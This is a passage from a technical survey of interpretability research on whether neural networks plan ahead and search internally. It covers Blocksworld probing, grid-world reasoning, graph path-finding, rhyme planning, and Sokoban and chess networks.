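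The source of the rule may also differ. A Mystery Blocksworld prompt states the preconditions of "attack", so a head that locates rules would have text to find. The training sequences that Emami and colleagues used contain no rules, so their models must have stored the preconditions in their weights during fine-tuning and may retrieve them in a completely different way.

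## How the next action is chosen, and how far ahead the choice looks

When several actions are valid, as at the start of the three-block problem, a model has to use the goal to choose between them. It could choose greedily, using a rule that depends only on the current state and the goal, such as "if a block has to move and something is on top of it, take off the top block". It could also look ahead, working out some later actions and choosing the next action to fit them.

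The two approaches often lead to the same action. At step 2, for example, the model is holding C and shouldn't stack it on B, because B has to be picked up later. A model that has already planned to pick up B will avoid this, but so will one that puts every block it removes on the table. Researchers have therefore searched models' hidden states for the later actions.

### Filling in the next block

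*Unlocking the Future* by Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) appears to be the first close study of this choice in Blocksworld. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, on 567 short problems with four to six coloured blocks. Each plan was a list of steps with a blank in every line. In one example, the black and green blocks start on their own, and the other pile is white on grey on red on blue. The goal is to have grey on black and red on blue, with green and white on their own.

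| Step | Text the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up … | white |
| 2 | stack white on top of … | table |
| 3 | pick up … | grey |
| 4 | stack grey on top of … | black |

The text supplies the verb, so the model never has to choose between kinds of action. "Pick up" also covers unstacking, and with four piles the model can legally name at most four blocks. On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six blanks, Llama filled in every blank correctly 61 per cent of the time and Vicuna 63 per cent. That is about 92 per cent per blank if all the blanks are equally hard. Men and colleagues then analysed 400 of the hardest problems that the models had solved.

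To find where in the network the answer appears, they applied the logit lens to the last token before each blank. They counted how often the top word matched the model's final answer, separately for the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward block and the whole hidden state. The top word from the whole hidden state settled on the answer between layers 15 and 20 of 32. In those layers, the attention output matched the answer much more often than the feed-forward output did. The attention heads seem to bring in the name of the chosen block from earlier in the prompt, much as the decision heads in the logic puzzles pick out the first word of a proof.

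However, the heads may only be retrieving a choice that other components computed. When the model processed the word "white", a feed-forward layer could already have marked the white block as the one to move, in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

Men and colleagues also estimated which parts of the prompt the attention heads were drawing on. They gave each earlier token a score:

*I* = |Σ *A* · ∂*L*/∂*A*|, summing over all attention heads in a layer

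Here *A* is the attention weight from the last token to the earlier one, and *L* is the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer. A token scores highly if the heads attend to it and a small change in that attention would noticeably change the loss. The goal scored highly at all six steps. Recent actions scored higher than older ones. At step 5, for example, the actions from steps 3 and 4 scored higher than those from steps 1 and 2.

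Surprisingly, the initial state wasn't one of the main sources, even though a block that hasn't moved is still where the initial state put it. But the goal comes after the initial state in the prompt, so the hidden states for the goal may already combine the two, for instance by marking "grey on black" as not yet true. The scores can't confirm this because they are estimates based on gradients, and nobody changed the attention to check them.

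### Looking for the later steps

If the models look ahead, their hidden states at step 1 should contain information about steps 2 to 6. Men and colleagues trained probes to predict all six answers from a single hidden state, using 320 of the problems for training and 80 for testing. At step 1, the best probe for step 6 was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for a random guess among six colours. Accuracy was lower for steps further in the future and rose as the model approached them. The researchers conclude that the models encode a few decisions in advance but have difficulty planning far ahead.

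A random guess is too easy a baseline, because the goal narrows down the last step considerably. The last block moved must end up in its final position, so its destination must be the table or a block that has something on top of it in the goal. In the example above, the goal contains "grey on black" and "red on blue". Red is already on blue, so only black and the table are plausible destinations. A probe could narrow down the last step this way from facts about the initial state and the goal, even if the model hadn't chosen any actions. Running the same probes on the models before fine-tuning would have given a fairer comparison.

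Men and colleagues also tested the effect of earlier steps directly. At each step, they set the attention keys of all colour words in earlier steps to zero, then restored one earlier step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In Vicuna, restoring step 2 raised the probability of the correct answer at step 6 by 0.24. Restoring step 3 had the largest effect on step 5, an increase of 0.46. They argue that these increases are causal evidence of look-ahead, because a greedy model would gain nothing from earlier decisions.

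This argument doesn't work, because a greedy model needs the earlier steps too. In the example, a model that can't see that white has already moved may well try to pick it up again at step 3. The experiment shows that the models use the history of the plan, which they need just to know where the blocks are. The method may also have let some information through, because a key of zero gives an attention score of zero, which softmax turns into a positive weight.

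All 400 problems were ones the models had solved, so the results can't show whether the later steps are missing from the hidden states when a plan goes wrong. Each test problem also had a single shortest plan, so every later answer follows from the prompt, and a probe can't separate what the model has chosen from what the problem requires. Problems with several equally good plans would be more informative, because a probe could then predict which one the model would follow. These models also filled in each blank without writing any reasoning first.

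### Before and after reasoning in a grid world

A reasoning model can work out its choice in the trace, which might change what its hidden states must contain. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, before and after it reasoned. The model had to reach a goal on a square grid by moving up, down, left or right one square at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid, including the walls. The model's moves were optimal 97 per cent of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79 per cent of the time on 15 × 15 grids. It made no suboptimal moves on grids without walls, but a third of its moves in full mazes were suboptimal.

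The researchers read hidden states at a few formatting tokens that appear at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the reasoning. They first tried to recover a map by training a probe to classify each square as open, a wall, the goal or the model's own position, given the hidden state and the square's coordinates. A small neural network labelled up to 76 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe on the same grids. The recovered maps usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but showed walls poorly. Map accuracy fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards.

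Arghal and colleagues then trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't base later predictions on its own earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the transformer predicted the next move correctly. A random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Decoder | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 45.5 | 50.6 |
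| Two layers | 41.5 | 66.5 |

For longer sequences, the decoder had to get every move right. The two-layer decoder did better after reasoning for sequences of up to four moves, but from five moves onwards it did better before reasoning, when it correctly predicted 7.3 per cent of five-move sequences and 3.8 per cent of seven-move sequences. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's representations, so that they go from containing a rough picture of the grid and the route to mostly supporting the next move.

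This would make sense, since the model only has to output one move after reasoning and no longer needs the rest of the grid. But the next-move result depends heavily on the decoder. With one layer, the gain from reasoning is only about five points, and before reasoning the one-layer decoder does better than the two-layer one. After reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, yet the best decoder still gets a third of the moves wrong. The formatting tokens probably hold only part of the decision, and the model can look up the rest in its own trace when it writes the move.

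The evidence about longer routes is weaker. The 7.3 per cent figure represents only 22 correct sequences out of 300 test cases. That is still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing, but routes through a grid tend to repeat the same move. If the hidden state shows only that the goal is somewhere to the right, "right" five times in a row is a reasonable guess. The researchers also varied the decoder's size to try to rule out the possibility that the decoder itself was computing the route. A four-layer version wasn't consistently better, which is some evidence against that possibility, though a larger decoder may also have overfitted the 3,000 training examples.

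Distance could also explain part of the change. Before reasoning, the formatting tokens come right after the grid. After reasoning, the whole trace is between them and the grid, so information about the grid might fade regardless of what the trace contains. Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length would distinguish between the two explanations.

The model may have made some bad moves by choosing sensibly from a wrong map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the map decoded from the model's hidden states. This share ranged from 88 per cent in nearly open grids to 37 per cent in full mazes, but a match by chance is more likely in open grids, where two of the four moves are often optimal. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did.

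Other bad moves seem to come from associations unrelated to the goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of the model's suboptimal moves went towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The final experiment patched in hidden states from grids where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's choice changed only when every layer was patched at once, and only at the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the formatting tokens had no effect. The maps and routes may therefore be readable in places where the model doesn't use them.

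### Short and long horizons

How far ahead a model's hidden states reach is sometimes called its planning horizon. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, argue that reasoning models have a short one. They studied Qwen3-32B and a seven-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning to reason about their 12 test tasks, which ranged from general knowledge to puzzles. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes a hidden state *h* through a narrow trained adapter and then through the model's own output step:

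*P* = softmax(GeLU((*h* + *e*) *A*) *B* *L*)

*A* and *B* are the adapter's weights, and *L* is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last hidden state into token scores. GeLU is a nonlinear function. The optional vector *e* specifies how many tokens ahead to predict.

In one puzzle, Parity, the model must decide whether a certain digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a list. Xu and colleagues measured the probability the probe gave to the correct answer after the trace had covered each of the last four digits. For the model they had trained, the values were 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.97, so the answer was not readable until the count was complete. In another puzzle, Cycle, the model reads a list of connections and decides whether a path exists between two points. The answer became readable only once the trace contained a complete path or loop.

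Other measurements supported the same conclusion. The probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but were less accurate further ahead. The probe was also poor at predicting the length of the trace, except in tasks where the length of the question revealed it. On general knowledge questions, it could sometimes read an answer near the start of the trace, but these early answers were less accurate than the ones Qwen3-32B gave when it answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore regard them as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a hidden plan.

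The Parity result shows that the model had not finished the calculation before writing it down. It is weaker evidence about planning, because someone who counts digits by hand may know exactly what they are going to do and still not know the answer until the last digit. In Blocksworld, the answer is the plan itself, so knowing what to do means knowing the answer. Predicting the next tokens is a more relevant test, but the probe looked only eight tokens ahead, and a single action such as "unstack C from A" takes at least four.

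In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found longer planning horizons in much smaller models. They trained networks the size of GPT-3 Small from scratch, some on an artificial grammar and others on finding paths. In the path task, the model read a shuffled list of connections between nodes and immediately wrote a path from node 1 to node 2, with two or four nodes in between.

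They worried that a probe might learn to do part of the task itself, so they compressed the hidden states into a limited set of codes and measured how much one code revealed about another. The measure is called mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))], summing over all pairs of codes *x* and *y*

It is zero if the two codes are independent. Here *X* summarised the model's hidden states for the prompt, and *Y* summarised the hidden state that produced a particular later token. Because the compression discards some information, only comparisons between values are meaningful.

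In the grammar task, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token ahead, but in the path task it stayed high for later nodes. On short paths, the hidden states for the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The second node is next to the goal, so the model may be working backwards, as QwQ-32B does in its written Mystery Blocksworld traces. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that there may instead be less uncertainty about that node.

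They also tested whether a model keeps track of options it doesn't take. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy path that shared no nodes. When a model solved a problem, they compared how much information its hidden states held about the correct path it hadn't written with how much they held about the decoy. The table gives the ratio for models with ordinary training and for models trained to predict several tokens at once.

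| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the hidden states represent an unused correct path differently from a wrong one. But this doesn't mean that the model compared the two correct paths and chose the better one. It could have marked every route from the start to the goal, perhaps by working through the graph layer by layer, and then followed one. The ratio also falls sharply on long paths, and even these are far shorter than most plans.

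These findings conflict less than they seem to. A model that has to write a path immediately can't correct a wrong first node, so it must do some of the work for later nodes before it writes anything. A reasoning model can do that work later, because it can try out a path in its trace and abandon it. Training should therefore make a model plan further ahead when it has no chance to reason in writing. The results within each study also vary by task. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the probe could predict tokens further ahead in Parity and Cycle, where the traces follow a regular pattern.

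The contrast is sharpest between Cycle and the path task because both involve finding a path through a list of connections. But without a trace, Qwen3-32B's answers on Cycle were close to random guesses. If the model can't work out the path in its hidden states, a probe has no early answer to detect. The networks trained by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues could find most paths without a trace, and their hidden states contained information about later nodes.

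How far ahead a model looks may also change as it writes. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes predicted features of chat models' answers, such as a choice of character, more accurately near the start and end of the answer than in the middle. Measuring at only one point could therefore suggest a long or short horizon for the same model, depending on the point chosen.

### What a causal test of look-ahead requires

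Almost all of this evidence comes from reading hidden states, and being able to read a future token doesn't prove that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the model wouldn't be planning. They propose two conditions that a representation has to meet before anyone calls it a plan:

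- Forward planning: it causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later on.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares the way for that word.

After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already have a representation of "Austin" that later makes it write "Austin". This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called. In Blocksworld, preparing the way means choosing earlier actions that make a later action's preconditions true. Unstacking C at step 1 is backward planning if the model chooses it because of a representation of picking up A later.

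The best-known causal evidence comes from a study of rhyme in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given a couplet's first line ending in "grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the ending changed. The same intervention had no effect at any other token. Suppressing "rabbit" could also change the middle of the line so that it led naturally to "habit". This example meets both conditions, but the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

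Hanna and Ameisen applied their conditions to Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the job that comes next. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to write "an", and on problems that models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. This is backward planning, but it extends only one word ahead. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line often changed the last word of the second. The words in between, however, didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so the models mostly planned forward but not backward.

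Rhyme also shows clearly that a model can hold information it doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. When they patched in the hidden state from a couplet with a different rhyme, the rhyme switched in up to 63 per cent of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but the patch had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line, and patching that word did change the rhyme. In Gemma, five attention heads carried most of the relevant information to the line break, though patching heads one at a time had revealed none of them.

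It therefore matters where researchers intervene. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models towards new rhymes by changing the hidden state of a single token near the end of the first line, and concluded that even models with one billion parameters plan ahead. Steering worked most consistently on the line's last word. But a model that only looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line would respond in the same way, because changing that word's hidden state is a bit like changing the prompt. A second test gives better evidence. The researchers removed the first line and the final rhyme, then had the model complete the second line again. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the model had at least partly prepared for that rhyme in the words before it.

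A comparable experiment in Blocksworld could start at step 2 of the three-block problem, with the model holding C. Researchers would look for a representation of the later action "pick up B" and remove it. If the probability of stacking C on B then rose, the planned action had been influencing the present one. They would also have to show that the removal left the goal "B on A" intact, because a greedy model uses the goal too. The masking experiment by Men and colleagues tests how earlier actions affect later choices. To show look-ahead, an experiment must find that an action the model hasn't written yet affects the one it is about to write.

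## Search within a single forward pass

To choose an action based on what could come after it, a model has to work out which later actions are possible. This is called search, and it involves following actions from state to state until a sequence connects the start to the goal. A model that picks an action without writing any reasoning has to search within one forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers.

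Most research on how transformers could search within a single forward pass uses path-finding on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. If nodes are states and edges are actions, a plan is a path from the start node to the goal node, and the next action is the first edge of that path. The three-block problem has 22 states, 13 with the hand empty and nine with it holding a block. They are joined by 21 edges, each standing for an action and its reverse, and the six-step plan is a path of six edges.

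This graph is a tree, so only one route joins any two states if the hand never undoes a move. With four blocks, the graph has 125 states and 136 edges, so it contains loops, and some states have several routes between them. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) points out that most proofs that models can learn a path-finding method through training cover only trees, where there is little need for real search.

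Path-finding experiments also tend to make the task easier by listing every edge in the prompt. A planning prompt gives the rules, and the model has to work out the edges. With ten blocks there are more than 100 million states, so a model could consider only a small part of the graph.

### Two ways to cover eight edges

Suppose a graph has two branches of eight edges each, both starting at node 0. One runs through nodes 1 to 8 in order, and the other through nodes 9 to 16. The prompt lists all 16 edges in random order, then gives node 0 as the start and node 8 as the goal. The model has to name the next node on the path to the goal, which is node 1. The two branches look alike from the start, so the model can't tell which one to take without following them.

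In backward tracing, the model starts at the goal, for example node 8. The first layer joins the two ends of each edge, so the position for node 8 also records that node 7 leads there. This layer also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, where the model will output its answer. In the next layer, an attention head at that last position attends to the edge that ends at 8 and copies node 7. The layer after that copies node 6, which leads to 7, and so on.

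In path merging, every node keeps a set of the nodes it can reach. After the first layer, node 1's set contains node 2, and node 2's set contains node 3. In the next layer, node 1 attends to node 2 and adds node 2's set to its own. All the other nodes do the same, so the distance each set covers can double with every layer.

| After layer | Backward tracing: latest node found | Path merging: farthest node in node 1's set |
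|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (the goal) | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 (the goal) |
| 5 | 4 | |
| 6 | 3 | |
| 7 | 2 | |
| 8 | 1 (the answer) | |
| 9 | 0 (the start) | |

Tracing the whole path takes nine layers, although the answer turns up in the eighth. Path merging takes four, plus perhaps one more to pick out the neighbour of node 0 whose set contains the goal. With *L* layers, the greatest distances are

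- backward tracing: *L* − 1 edges
- path merging: 2^(*L* − 1) edges

The doubling works the same way as combining neighbouring actions to track a state. It needs much more storage than tracing because all 17 nodes must hold growing sets, while tracing keeps a single chain.

Tracing backwards makes sense here because only one edge leads into each node, so the model has no choices to make. Going forwards, it would have to guess at node 0. For the same reason, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) treats finding the path from the root of a tree to the goal as harder than finding the reverse path, which the model has to find first and then turn round. In Blocksworld, several actions can lead into the same state, so a model working backwards would also have to choose between them.

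### Backward tracing in a small transformer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) provides the most thorough evidence for backward tracing. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters on trees of 16 nodes. The model read a list of edges, a goal and the root, then wrote the path from the root to the goal. The entire path was correct for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

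Probes showed that the first layer does the preparation described above. From the hidden state at the node where an edge ends, a probe could barely identify the edge before the first layer (F1 of 0.11) but did so perfectly after it. In later layers, what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads find the edge that ends at the current node and copy the node at its other end.

They tested this account with causal scrubbing, a strict form of patching. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two edges above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that place. The researchers made such swaps and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

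share kept = (*L*_scrubbed − *L*_random) / (*L*_model − *L*_random)

The *L* terms are the losses for the model with swapped outputs, random guessing and the intact model, respectively. For paths of up to five edges, the most that six layers can trace, the model with swapped outputs kept close to 100 per cent of its performance. This is strong evidence because the swap changes everything about the tree except the one node that the head is supposed to supply.

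The model could also solve longer paths by tracing backwards from several other nodes at once, using positions with no other use, such as commas, and then joining the resulting chains at the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues call this joining "path merging", but it combines a few chains at one position and doesn't double sets at every node. When they replaced the hidden states at the spare positions with ones from other trees, predictions didn't change for paths of up to four edges and changed very little for five, but they got considerably worse for longer paths.

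The model also used a shortcut that required hardly any search. The goal was always a leaf, a node with nothing below it, so any neighbour that is a leaf but not the goal must be a dead end. The last two layers lowered the scores of leaves and raised those of the current node's other children. This often helped on long paths, so a correct answer there doesn't prove that the model had found the whole route.

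Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root, though they trained the model on shuffled lists. They mention preliminary signs that other orders produce similar mechanisms.

### Path merging and larger graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of the doubling method. The graphs had no loops, but unlike in trees, several edges could lead into one node. The model only had to name the next node on a path to the goal.

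The choice of training problems was critical. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead, even though its training data included some such problems. The researchers designed a "balanced" set in which every search distance was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer model trained on this set was almost perfect on graphs with up to 41 nodes, including problems with 20 steps of look-ahead. Six layers can't trace 20 edges one at a time from a single position, so the model must have been joining longer pieces of the path somehow.

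To find out how the models searched, Saparov and colleagues set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value, and marked a weight as important if this lowered the score of the model's answer by more than a threshold. For each important weight, they then changed one input node or position at a time to see which ones the weight depended on. They used the results to map how information flowed through the network for each prompt. They counted a prompt as explained if an unbroken series of path-merging steps carried every node on the path to the final answer. Path merging explained almost all the prompts they examined in the trained models, but not in an untrained one.

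This test intervenes on the network, but it is more lenient than causal scrubbing. It discards important attention steps that are neither merges nor copies from nodes connected to the start or goal, so Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also have used other methods. The merges often joined smaller sets than they could have. The model had more layers than it needed, so training did not require it to double the distance with each merge. A model trained on distances of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

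The method was hard to learn for larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 copies of an eight-layer model for each graph size, giving each copy 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of copies that learned the task fell almost to zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner but did not improve on it any more reliably. The researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to give transformers robust search abilities, though they allow that far larger models might behave differently.

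The analysis also used a transformer in which each token could attend to the whole prompt, including the text after it. In a language model, the token for node 1 can only collect information from edges listed before it, so merging at every node would work less well when the edges come in an unhelpful order. Models with the usual one-way attention had the same trouble with larger graphs, but this result doesn't show which search method they used.

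### How deep trained and frontier models can search

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested much larger models in April 2026. They used star graphs like the one with two branches above, with between two and ten equally long branches. The model had to name the first node on the branch that ends at the goal, without writing any reasoning. To compare different numbers of branches *k*, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

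skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A score of 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Each model trained on a single path length, so it couldn't learn an easy version first and then extend it. The lengths started at three edges and increased until a model failed.

| Model | Longest path learned | Numbers of branches solved at that length (out of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
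| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | all |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 | all |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

An enormous increase in size thus raised the limit by only two edges. The number of layers doesn't seem to be the bottleneck, since small transformers with 16 or 32 layers still failed at four edges. The search method itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. After training only on five-edge paths, Qwen3-32B was still above chance at eight edges, although it had learned nothing when trained directly on six. (For GPT-4o, the paper gives a limit of eight in one place and implies nine in another.) Training on the final answer alone apparently gives a model too little help to find a long search procedure from scratch. This also explains why the balanced training set, which mixed short and long paths, let much smaller models handle much longer paths.

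The exact limits are less certain than they look. Qwen3-32B learned five-edge paths with four or five branches but not with two, which should be easier, and GPT-4o failed only with four branches. This pattern seems partly due to luck, so more attempts with different random starting points might raise some of the limits. GPT-4o's results are also less certain because it had only 100 training examples.

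The researchers couldn't fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March 2026), so they tested it with its hidden reasoning switched off and worked examples in the prompt. It reached seven edges, meaning only that it did detectably better than chance at that length for at least one number of branches. At six edges, its skill was between 0.36 and 0.76, so with ten branches it was right about 42 per cent of the time. At eight edges, the length in the example above, it did no better than chance. Newer models may do better.

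The evidence about how these models search comes mostly from the small transformer. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis measured the share of the last token's attention to the edges that went to edges on the correct branch. If attention were spread evenly over *k* branches, this share would be 1/*k*. When the model failed, the share was almost exactly 1/*k*, such as 0.34 with three branches and 0.10 with ten. When the model succeeded with three or more branches, the share was well above 1/*k*, and attention followed the correct branch back from the goal towards the start.

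This fits backward tracing, but nobody intervened on the attention to confirm it. The measurement also covers only the last token, so it wouldn't detect merging at other positions. With two branches, the model solved the three-edge problem while spreading its attention evenly. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis suggest that it followed one branch forwards and chose the other if the first didn't reach the goal. In a three-edge path, the answer is only two edges from the goal, so even a clear backward pattern shows a very short trace.

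The fine-tuned language models' mistakes support the same conclusion. When paths were longer than they had learned to handle, the models often named a node on the correct branch that was too far from the start, as one would expect if they were tracing back from the goal and ran out of steps. Such answers made up 95 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. Models that hadn't learned the task never showed this pattern.

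### Looking up a route

A model that has seen the same graph throughout training may not need to search it. In *ALPINE* (2024), Wang, Shen and colleagues studied transformers that learn a graph from example paths. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a task of this kind, where the prompt gives only a start and a goal and the model must produce a valid path between them. To pick the next node, the model needs to know which nodes the current node has an edge to (adjacency) and which nodes can reach the goal (reachability).

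Wang, Shen and colleagues worked out mathematically what training does to a simplified transformer with one layer, one attention head and attention fixed in the ideal way. Its weights learn a table of adjacent nodes and a table of reachable goals, but the second table includes only the connections that training paths showed directly. If one path went from node 1 to node 5 and another from node 5 to node 9, the table wouldn't list node 9 as reachable from node 1 unless some training path had shown it. The researchers also compared the weights of trained models with the true tables. Both the mathematical analysis and this comparison concern what the weights contain, and neither is a causal test like swapping activations.

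Something similar could happen in a model fine-tuned on small Blocksworld problems. A five-block problem has only 866 states, few enough for a model to learn which moves lead towards which goals without searching. The models that Emami and colleagues fine-tuned on three to five blocks did much worse on larger problems, which fits this explanation, although other explanations fit too.

### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

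Researchers understand search better in some networks trained on games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of a network with 1.29 million parameters that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network is recurrent, not a transformer. It runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps its hidden state from one move to the next.

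The hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number per grid square. In 59 of them, the path channels, these numbers form a plan. A high value for a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right at some point. To test this, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the box channels to make the network take a different action that they had chosen, it did so 86 per cent of the time.

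The network builds a plan in pieces, using small grids of weights called kernels that carry activity from one square to its neighbours:

1. Some kernels mark a first step beside each box and each target.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which stop a piece from growing into a square where the move would be impossible.
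4. If a piece runs into a dead end, the same kernels spread the negative value back along it and erase it. Another route can then take its place.

The negative values serve as a precondition check. They remove an illegal push while the network is still building the plan, rather than after it has chosen an action. The fourth step is a form of backtracking without written text.

When two routes lead to the same target, channels for different directions compete at each square, and the one with the highest value suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which going down and then right was as good as going right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within a couple of moves only one remained active. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active, which confirms that these kernels are responsible for the choice.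 Channels for moves further in the future don't compete in this way, so the network can store a later plan for a square that another box will cross first.

The network usually takes the shorter route because the pieces of that route meet sooner, but it doesn't seem to calculate which route is shorter. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two paths. The earlier *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't form several complete plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later account fits that conclusion, since it describes pieces of plans competing square by square.

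They also used their account to modify the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Multiplying the plan extension kernels by 1.4 helped it keep longer paths stable and solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kernels and competition in four other separately trained copies of the network.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search program, but the network can also choose moves alone, in one forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of the network that is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters and treats each of the board's 64 squares as one token. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

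In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network plans the rook move in advance, its hidden state at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by making a small change to the board that altered the best move, then patching hidden states from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the player's follow-up move (h4 in this puzzle) lowered the log odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Patching the most important of the other squares lowered them by less than a third as much.

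A single attention head in layer 12 carries much of this information. It often attends from the square of the first move to the square of the follow-up. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one attention weight to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Zeroing all the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect. Other heads attend between squares that a knight, bishop or rook can move between, and the network appears to use them to compute what a piece could do from its new square.

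Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles in which the network was roughly evenly split between two first moves. Disrupting the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network favour the other line's first move, so both lines influence the decision. Cruz also found effects from the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. He couldn't rule out that the network recognises elaborate patterns instead of planning.

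A working search doesn't guarantee the right choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a version of the logit lens to the same network and found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, where a middle layer favours the correct move but the network outputs a different one. Patching showed that the look-ahead still worked in these positions. The correct move was a sacrifice in 87 per cent of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered it away from safe play, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This steering would favour sacrifices even if the network had never looked ahead, so the recovery mainly supports the claim that a preference for safe play causes the errors. The evidence that the network looked ahead but did not act on the result comes from the patching.

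### Why language models may work differently

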